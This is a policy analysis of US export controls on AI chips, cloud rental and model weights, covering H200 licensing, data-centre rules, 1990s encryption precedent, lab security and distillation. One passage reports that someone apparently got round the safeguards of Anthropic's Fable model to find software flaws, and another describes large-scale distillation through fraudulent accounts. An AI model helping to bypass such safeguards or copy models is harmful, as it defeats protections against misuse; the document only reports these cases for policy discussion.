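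In July Nvidia said the US government had promised to grant licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Nvidia told investors that it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if the obstacles eased, but it sold about $50 million worth because Beijing was discouraging purchases and Nvidia had reportedly halted production. Huang's argument holds only if the Chinese government lets its developers depend on American chips, which it did not do in this case.

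### Opening the Chinese market to the H200

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 uses the H100's arithmetic circuits with faster memory, so it has the same TPP, nearly seven times the H20's. BIS set out the terms in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January 2026. For a chip below the limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, BIS drops the presumption of denial and decides case by case if these conditions hold:

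- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the seller reports how many it has shipped there.
- American supply is sufficient, so the export will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips.
- Production for China will not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
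- The sale does not break the separate rules on military and other prohibited users.
- The buyer has physical security, screens its own customers and keeps barred parties from using the chips remotely. The application lists any remote users from China, Russia and six other countries.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment in the United States before export.

The volume cap is looser than it may sound. If Nvidia sells a million H200s to American customers, it can sell 500,000 to China, a third of the combined total. The cap is looser still if the count includes H200s that American companies bought in 2024 and 2025, when the H200 was among Nvidia's best chips.

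BIS can check the laboratory's results and the shipment numbers. The promise about foundry capacity is much harder to check because it depends on what TSMC would have made instead. While TSMC's factories are full, almost any wafer for China displaces another, so a strict reading of the promise would block most sales and a lenient one would block none. BIS at least has time to look closely, since it expected only about 100 more applications a year.

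The new policy covers only exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for re-exports to China and for Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere. Alibaba could therefore get a licence for H200s in Shanghai but would probably not get one for the same chips in Malaysia. Chips made in Taiwan also have to pass through the United States, where the laboratory tests them and the government can collect a tariff.

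Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the policy by saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Huang had also said that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. But the policy gave up much of the restriction on training in exchange for sales that might not last.

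### What Nvidia shipped

The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips to China, about 2% of its revenue. Hopper is the generation that includes the H200, and Nvidia didn't publish a separate H200 figure. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, the sales would amount to roughly 70,000 chips.

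Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's, because at the same price 600,000 chips would be worth about $20 billion, more than eight times the quarter's reported sales. Nvidia may have sold some of them in earlier quarters, or may not count a sale until delivery. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the volume cap would allow these shipments only if at least 1.2 million H200s had gone to American customers.

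On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China", according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before in a scandal that drew attention to Nvidia's dealings with China. He has since returned.

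Political caution could plausibly explain the halt, since Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. But the halt may have cost Nvidia little if Beijing was already keeping most of the chips out. Nvidia had also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the administration never agreed.

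### Is it legal to charge for a licence?

Critics of the 15% share had two legal objections. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, forbids fees in connection with a licence application. The Constitution also forbids any tax or duty on exports from a state. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because the charge rose with the value of the cargo rather than with the services the exporter used, and a percentage of revenue has the same defect.

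The government's first answer, given by the White House press secretary in August 2025, was that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. Later that month Kress told investors that Washington had published no regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia agreed to pay in order to get the licences, so the possible defence that the payment is voluntary, and therefore neither a fee nor a tax, is not very convincing.

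For the H200, the government changed the charge to a 25% tariff, imposed when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. This version is easier to defend legally, because the Constitution allows duties on imports and a 1962 trade law lets a president impose them on national security grounds. A court could still treat the tariff as a charge on exports, since the chips enter the country only to be re-exported. Such a case may never come to court, because the company best placed to sue wants the licences.

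If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion in sales, it raised about $600 million in a quarter. That is a small sum for the federal government, but it creates a bad incentive in a licensing system, because the government earns nothing when BIS refuses a licence.

### First refusal for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required a company to offer its advanced chips to American buyers before it could get a licence to sell them to China or another country of concern. The company would also have had to certify that no American orders were waiting and that the foreign buyer was not getting better terms.

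A right of first refusal restricts exports only while chips are scarce. If American companies have all the chips they want, they decline the offer and the sale to China can go ahead, subject to the other licensing rules. The act was therefore more a way to ration scarce chips than to deny them to China. Its effect would also have depended on price, because if American buyers had to match Chinese bids, a rich enough Chinese company could have outbid a small American one.

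Nvidia said that its sales abroad did not deprive American customers, and it successfully lobbied Congress to drop the act from the 2025 defence bill. The H200 conditions of January 2026 adopted part of the idea in a weaker form. The seller certifies that the exports will not harm American orders, but American buyers have no right to claim the chips. Eastland reports that at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang said the best chips should go to American companies. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the act, asked why Nvidia had then spent $5 million fighting it. Huang replied that he didn't know the details of the bill.

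### Review by Congress and the defence bill

Banks now sponsors the AI Overwatch Act with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. Brian Mast, the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the original House version in December 2025. It borrowed its procedure from the rules for arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to notify two committees before licensing advanced chips for a country of concern, and Congress would then have 30 days to block the licence with a joint resolution.

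The president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. The review would still force the administration to explain a licence before the chips were exported, and a company might drop a sale it did not want debated in public.

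The ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class sales is a stronger measure because it leaves no licence to negotiate over. Trump has repeatedly said he doesn't want China to have Blackwell chips, but he allowed H200 sales to China after meeting Xi Jinping. A ban in law would be harder to trade away at the next summit. H200s are a generation older and would apparently stay under case-by-case review. According to The Korea Times, the White House added the bill's provisions on overseas data centres, though it had not endorsed the bill.

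The defence bill was expected to carry the act. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee approved the Senate version by 18 votes to 9 in June. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own version by 219 to 206 on 22 July. By then Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version over military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost. Congressional leaders nevertheless negotiated a combined text.

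By 4 December 2026 they had agreed to include the Overwatch, Match and Chip Security Acts but had not released the text. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. Supporters could try again, probably with help from Hakeem Jeffries, who backs the chip provisions and is the Democrat in line to become Speaker of the House.

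## Third-country data centres and rented computing

A Chinese developer can rent a thousand Nvidia chips in Malaysia without ever receiving them. It sends its data and software over the network and gets back a trained model. Export law applies when someone ships a listed item or transfers controlled software or technology, and the data centre does neither. WilmerHale quotes the old BIS guidance on cloud computing, which gave this reason for not controlling the service.

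The October 2023 rule came close to covering rental, because it required a licence worldwide for chips meant "for an entity" headquartered in China. It was unclear whether those words stopped a Malaysian company from buying chips and renting them to Alibaba, and many companies assumed they did not. National Law Review points out that this made some smuggling unnecessary, since a provider could apparently deliver the same computing to China legally.

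In May 2025 BIS warned that companies might need a licence to supply chips or support if they knew these would help train AI models for Chinese companies. But the warning rested on controls aimed at weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so it was unclear whether it covered ordinary commercial training. BIS could also have attached conditions on renting to the export licences it granted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that BIS had not historically done so, and suggests that Washington may have deliberately let Chinese companies keep renting computing through the cloud. Rental keeps them as customers of American providers, lets the US government see what they are doing, and allows it to cut off their access later.

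The last of these reasons is the most convincing, because a provider can cut off a tenant in a day, whereas a chip shipped to Shenzhen stays there. The argument about visibility is weaker. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) finds that providers do not publish how much compute Chinese customers rent and, as far as its author knows, do not report it to the government either.

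### How much computing Chinese firms rent

Without figures from the providers, analysts have to infer how much AI computing China gets through remote access. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

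The Russian technology site ServerNews reports the quantities behind the forecast. Chinese firms would rent 1 million of a total 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 (22%) and 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027 (32%), so "a quarter" slightly overstates the 2026 share. The totals include Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggled chips. Rental would supply about 43% of the growth between the two dates. The institute was urging Washington to restrict cloud access when it published these numbers, so the forecast presumably does not account for the November 2026 rule.

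ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts supply and gets a lower total, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. It adds up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and an estimate of access to Western clouds. The two counts may refer to different dates, which matters a lot because the total nearly doubles in a year.

A second ChinaTalk author, who had not seen the first number, started from demand. He estimated that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Assuming the chips serving them work at 55% of capacity, he raised this to 431,000, then added 128,000 for training. He then assumed that only 20% of China's fleet is in operation at any moment, which brought the total to 2.8 million.

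The demand estimate is too uncertain for its match with the supply count to be very reassuring. The author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the share in operation, and that range alone gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Subtracting the chips China owns from such an uncertain estimate cannot establish the rented share.

Rentals to Chinese customers are also hard to detect because the providers are so large. The post on cloud rental uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the main American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. Renting 6% of that to Chinese customers would account for the institute's entire figure for 2026. A quarter of China's capacity is therefore a plausible estimate, but the public evidence cannot rule out half as much or considerably more.

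### The 12 million TPP limit

Since 19 November 2026, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations has required a licence for some sales of advanced chips to foreign data centres. A seller needs one if it knows that the chips, or servers containing them, are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. BIS decides applications case by case, and its usual licence exceptions do not apply.

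A site exceeds the limit with 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's B300s. If a site in Norway rents 500 H100s to one Chinese firm and 300 to another, the total is 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the limit even though neither customer's share would do so alone.

This is a low limit for the industry. A set of 758 H100s draws less than a megawatt, while BIS had earlier told exporters to look closely at data centres of 10 megawatts or more, according to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement*. The limit is also less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year without a licence.

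However, TPP measures speed, so the limit does not cap how much computing a customer uses over time. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or two months on its 2,048 H800s. A customer with 757 H100s, one below the limit, could supply the same number of chip-hours in about five months, so the limit would delay a model of that size by three months. Today's largest training runs use far more computing and would take years under the limit.

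Splitting the chips between sites does not help if the sites are "linked data centers", meaning that they share work or resources as a single pool. They can be linked over a network, without a dedicated cable. A Chinese firm could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. If it ran one training job across all ten, the sites would arguably be linked, but each operator would see only its own part.

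The rule exempts computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, provided that the supplier files a report with BIS. A Chinese shopping site can therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to choose which products to show customers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the definition excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software, so a system that also writes product descriptions is not exempt. The exemption is hard to police because the customer can switch the chips to training a language model without moving or rewiring them.

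### Duties after delivery

The control still applies after the chips are installed. If a data centre in Norway buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and a year later rents 800 of them to a Chinese firm, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. The operator needs permission, even if another company imported the chips. Sellers must warn buyers of this requirement. The rule has no exception for American operators abroad, so Microsoft has the same duty in Norway as a local company.

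Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or face "future export restrictions". The rule does not define a significant volume, though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to assume that the 12 million TPP limit applies. Operators must hold the licence by the deadline, and Legal 500 notes that the rule leaves open what happens to applicants still waiting. Public comments are open until 19 January, so operators have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the terms.

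This is stricter than BIS's guidance of May 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* reports that, under that guidance, genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using their chips.

### Knowing the customer's customers

The control depends on what the seller knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. To show that it lacks knowledge, a seller must now collect information on how the data centre screens its own customers and be able to give it to BIS. The screening has to cover indirect ownership and control, so that a Chinese company cannot escape the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. If the data centre's answers leave a doubt that the seller can't resolve, BIS presumes knowledge.

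The duty also applies to some customers from outside the listed countries. Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation that the rule covers such a customer if it trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or provides models to one. Without the first case, ByteDance could get around the rule by hiring a start-up in Singapore to rent the chips. The last case is very broad and, read literally, could cover a French developer that trains a model in Norway and sells access to a single Chinese business.

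A seller can verify only some of this. It can look up its buyer's parent company, estimate a site's size from its power supply, and ask for the operator's screening records. BIS had already told exporters to be suspicious of a rental company that could not confirm its users were not from China. But a server builder cannot independently check a list of tenants, and the operator may not want to share that list with a supplier that also serves its competitors.

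The operator can see which account uses which chips, and for how long. It usually cannot see what the customer is training or who is paying the customer. The presumption against data centres that refuse to answer will therefore expose those that stay silent, but one that submits a neat, false customer list may pass. Toshiba Machine similarly used false paperwork to get its milling machines past the Japanese licensing office.

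### What BIS says the 2023 rule already covered

BIS also claims that much of this rental was already illegal before November 2026. According to its new rule, the words "for an entity" in the 2023 control have always covered chips for a data centre in which a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing, as well as shipments addressed to a Chinese company. BIS says companies in violation should report themselves.

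The older control has no minimum size, so it can apply to sites that the new one doesn't cover. The table shows how the controls apply to four sites with H100s if "primary user" means a single company.

| Chips at the site | Rented to Chinese firms | TPP rented to them | Over 12 million TPP? | One firm over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 to one, 300 to another | 12.7 million | Yes | No |
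| 1,000 | 450 to each of two | 14.2 million | Yes | No |
| 400 | 250 to one | 4.0 million | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 700 to one | 11.1 million | No | No |

The claim about the past is hard to reconcile with BIS's own conduct. Its cloud guidance had not restricted rental, and WilmerHale point out that BIS had urged Congress to give it power over remote access by law. A company that knew both facts could reasonably have concluded that rental was legal. BIS has a stronger case where a Chinese firm arranged the purchase of the chips and rented the entire data centre, because that firm then appears to be their effective owner.

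### Licences for five countries and the Emirates

The new rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Department can add others. It reviews applications case by case, considering the effect on US security, the quality of the country's export controls and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. Goods already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

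Because these sales now need a licence, BIS can attach the conditions on renting that it did not use before. A licence for a Malaysian data centre could forbid all Chinese tenants or require a yearly list of them. These conditions have a stronger legal basis than the data-centre control because the buyer accepts them in order to get the chips.

Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the country licence if the supplier reports to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, the reports must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the product and its classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will learn from them how many chips American companies install in the five countries, but not how much of that computing they rent to each customer. An American company in Johor that rents 800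 H100s to Chinese firms still needs permission under the data-centre control.

The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms under a separate rule of July 2026. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes approval, and none is needed if the recipient and all end users are on a list of approved entities. The data-centre control still applies to those entities. A&O Shearman report the same presumption of approval for countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia. Singapore therefore faces a less favourable review than Saudi Arabia, although Washington had put Saudi Arabia under a licence requirement years earlier. Diversion risk may explain part of the difference, but the terms for the Emirates also look like the result of diplomacy.

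### Objections from hosts and industry

Malaysia has publicly accepted the aim of the controls. Its trade ministry said on 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, that the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The ministry was responding to the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, and was looking into whether chips had left Malaysia. Serving Chinese tenants from chips in Malaysia does not require moving the chips out of the country, and it brings in the data-centre investment the ministry said it welcomed.

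Host countries have reason to complain about competition, because a Malaysian operator has to wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same country does not. The United States also imposed the licence requirement without first negotiating a common control with them, which CoCom's members would have expected. But a host government should be able to help its companies' applications under the review criteria by improving its export controls and cooperating more closely with BIS.

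Industry objects mainly to the low limit, the undefined terms and the cost of investigating customers two steps away. A bigger problem for the policy is that the new control does not cover chips rented inside the United States, because they have not been exported. A Chinese firm could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without BIS approval under this rule, while renting 800 in Norway would require a licence. If Chinese tenants move to American sites, the rule will bring business to the United States without denying them much computing.

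Some tenants who cannot move would presumably turn to smuggled chips, as Soviet buyers did when legal sales of silicon stopped. Others will use Chinese chips. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027. Neither source could easily replace a million H100-equivalents at short notice, so the rule should still reduce their total computing power if BIS enforces it and American data centres do not make up the shortfall.

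### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS's authority is strongest when a seller ships new chips, because the law clearly lets it control exports according to their end use. It also has a reasonable argument when a data centre changes how it uses its chips, since its regulations have long treated a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer. The 90-day requirement is the most doubtful part, because an operator that has served the same Chinese tenant since 2024 is neither shipping chips nor changing how they are used. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition its licence would lift. A court may not settle the question soon, because the Export Control Reform Act shields most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, and a company might have to wait until BIS penalised it before it could challenge the rule.

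The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of this doubt. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it, arguing that physical export controls let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). It has not become law.

The act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, without having to identify an export or transfer. Since chips inside the United States are also subject to the regulations, the new power would apparently extend to American data centres, which the November rule does not cover. The act would not set a limit, so BIS would still have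 to decide how much computing a Chinese customer may rent and how providers should check.

Like any other pending bill, it lapses when the new Congress convenes in January. The AI Overwatch Act's provisions on remote access have a better chance of passing, but it is unclear whether they would give BIS the same power.

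## Controlling model weights

Inspecting server shipments and cutting off data-centre tenants do not help once a model's weights have left the developer's machines. A trillion-weight model stored as a 1-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits, can cross a 1-gigabit-per-second link in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. The file travels as ordinary network traffic, usually encrypted, and does not pass through customs.

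The recipient still needs chips, but not many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the file, and they would cost about $440,000 in total at launch prices. Chip controls therefore limit how many people a stolen model can serve, but they do little to stop a well-funded group from running one copy.

### Classification 4E091

The United States has written one formal export control on weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created control-list entry 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement with a presumption of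 denial.

Engineers estimate training operations by multiplying the number of weights used per token by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. A trillion-weight model that uses all its weights for every token reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V3 uses only 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

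A licence exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries send closed weights anywhere except to arms-embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS also placed no new restriction on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model requests, so a model's answers could still go almost anywhere.

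Openly published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if their training used more than 10^26 operations. This made the control temporary for any given model. If officials had judged power by performance, a closed American model would have become exempt as soon as anyone, including a Chinese developer, openly published a better one.

4E091 also had its own foreign direct product rule. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* explains that the rule covered weights trained anywhere in the world at facilities built around American AI chips. If an Indian company had trained a large closed model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Singapore. BIS would have had trouble detecting a violation, since the file would not have passed through an American port and the company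 would have held the record of how much computing it used.

None of this was tested, because BIS gave up enforcing the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply. According to National Law Review, the only later acknowledgement of that decision in the Federal Register, in July 2026, covered chips and did not mention weights. BIS could therefore have revived the control on weights without notice until 19 November 2026, when it removed both 4E091 and the related foreign direct product rule.

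### What the law still covers

Without 4E091, unpublished weights probably fall under the general rules for software and technology that BIS hasn't listed. Under those rules, a company needs a licence to send them to an embargoed country, to a party on the Entity List or for a prohibited military use. The regulations don't cover published weights. An American developer therefore apparently doesn't need a licence to sell its weights to a Chinese company that has no military ties and isn't on the Entity List, although a data centre in Norway needs one to rent that company 800 H100s.

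Some chip controls also restrict the transfer of weights. When BIS opened H200 sales to case-by-case review in January 2026, it required cloud companies receiving the chips to promise not to transfer weights trained on them. Buyers who want more chips have a reason to comply, but BIS would find a breach very hard to detect.

Stealing model weights is illegal regardless of export rules. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government, and developers can sue for trade secret theft and breach of contract. These laws punish thieves within reach of an American court, but they don't recover the weights.

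BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. It did so for Nvidia's H20 chip, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used such a letter for a frontier model.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because US law can treat releasing technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. Anthropic had no immediate, reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

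Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Fable is a public version with safeguards against such use. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that the models would be diverted to military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but it didn't publish its evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the technique had found only minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find too. If that is correct, the order denied foreign users very little that they couldn't get from other models.

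The order rested directly on export-control law. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this section before. The second is a BIS regulation on items that might go to military intelligence services in listed countries.

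Both stretched the existing rules. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, yet the order covered Canadians and Norwegians. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that such letters usually concern specific counterparties and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

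Legion LegalTech, a California company, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the Mythos restriction, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models. However, S&P Global (2026) describes only a partial reversal, and National Law Review wrote in July that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions. These accounts could all be right if the government ended the licence requirement but Anthropic kept Mythos on restricted release.

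The order still gave the government leverage over other developers. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to officials before release. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part. He also said that the letter hadn't needed the interagency review that a licence application gets. OpenAI had already agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners.

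Cutting off access is much easier than recovering weights, because the developer can do it in minutes and undo it later. But it works only while the developer has the sole copy, and it hurts many users who pose no risk. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that build on them.

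### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Encryption software is the closest precedent because, like model weights, it is a file that anyone can copy. Until the end of 1996 the United States listed it as a munition and required companies to get a State Department licence to export strong versions, because the National Security Agency wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

From 1992 American companies could export encryption products fairly easily if the keys were no longer than 40 bits, so Netscape offered an American browser with 128-bit keys and a foreign one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the foreign version in eight days, using computers at his research institute and two universities. Keys of 40 bits had become too weak to protect credit cards, but American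 software companies were still limited to selling this much weaker product abroad.

Publication did more damage to the controls. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, since the rules didn't cover printed matter. The State Department had decided in 1994 that anyone could export the code printed in another book, but that a floppy disk with the same code needed a licence.

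That distinction was hard to defend in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, holding that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on publication. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before it could do so. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. The Supreme Court never settled the question.

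The courts were only part of the reason the government relaxed its controls. A 1999 survey by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so foreign buyers had alternatives. Online shops and banks also needed strong encryption. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the controls, allowed most encryption exports, whatever the key length, after a technical review. It also let people publish source code online if they notified the government.

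Encryption products are still on the control list, and sellers must submit some of them to BIS for classification or report them, but few ordinary sales now need an individual licence. Software also continued to support the weak encryption required by the old rules after those rules had ended. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using the export-grade keys of the 1990s.

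Closed weights should be easier to control than encryption was. A good mathematician abroad could write a strong encryption program from published papers, but rebuilding a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of money. Only a few companies hold such weights, and they want to keep them private for commercial reasons. Once weights are published, controlling them looks much like controlling encryption. Developers could also use Bernstein's argument to challenge a licence requirement for open weights in court. They would say that publishing a model communicates research, and the government would answer that nobody can read a trillion numbers the way a programmer reads code. 4E091 avoided this dispute by exempting open weights.

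### Theft and laboratory security

Export controls depend on the owner deciding where the weights go. A thief takes them without the owner's consent, so a developer's security does more to protect weights than any licence. The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research institute RAND, sets out five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before.

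| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One professional looking for an easy target | Several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

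Keeping weights from China's intelligence services requires at least the fourth security level, or the fifth if those services make stealing a model a top priority. RAND expected reaching the fifth level to take years of work and help from national security agencies.

Laboratories have claimed less than that. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new security standard should stop most attackers, including organised criminals. The claim excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, so it corresponds to most of RAND's third level. Google DeepMind's safety framework names RAND levels as targets for models with particular dangerous abilities, but doesn't claim to have reached them. Outsiders can't easily check either company's security.

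Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which makes a large file slow to steal. At 10 megabits a second, the same terabyte would take more than nine days to leave, giving security staff much longer to notice.

People with authorized access can also leak weights. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. A licensing office that approved a foreign recipient of closed weights would take the same risk, because one careless employee of the recipient could leak them.

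### Distillation

A competitor can gain much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student can learn skills that would have been expensive to develop from scratch, though it doesn't become an exact copy of the teacher.

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how well distillation works by training smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, with its own R1 model as the teacher. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on a difficult American school mathematics contest, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini.

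In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was distilling American models. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a broader accusation against Chinese groups in April.

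The accusations against MiniMax and Moonshot are more serious than the one against DeepSeek because they involve more exchanges. MiniMax's alleged exchanges total 16 times the number of training examples DeepSeek used for its student models, while DeepSeek's total less than a fifth of that number. But an exchange isn't necessarily a training example, since companies also query rival models to compare them with their own. Anthropic traced the accounts through its own records, which outsiders can't inspect.

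Chinese officials rejected Kratsios's accusation. DeepSeek had said in 2025 that it had trained its base model on web pages, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models, and that it had not deliberately distilled those models. Other critics pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't affect whether distillation weakens export controls.

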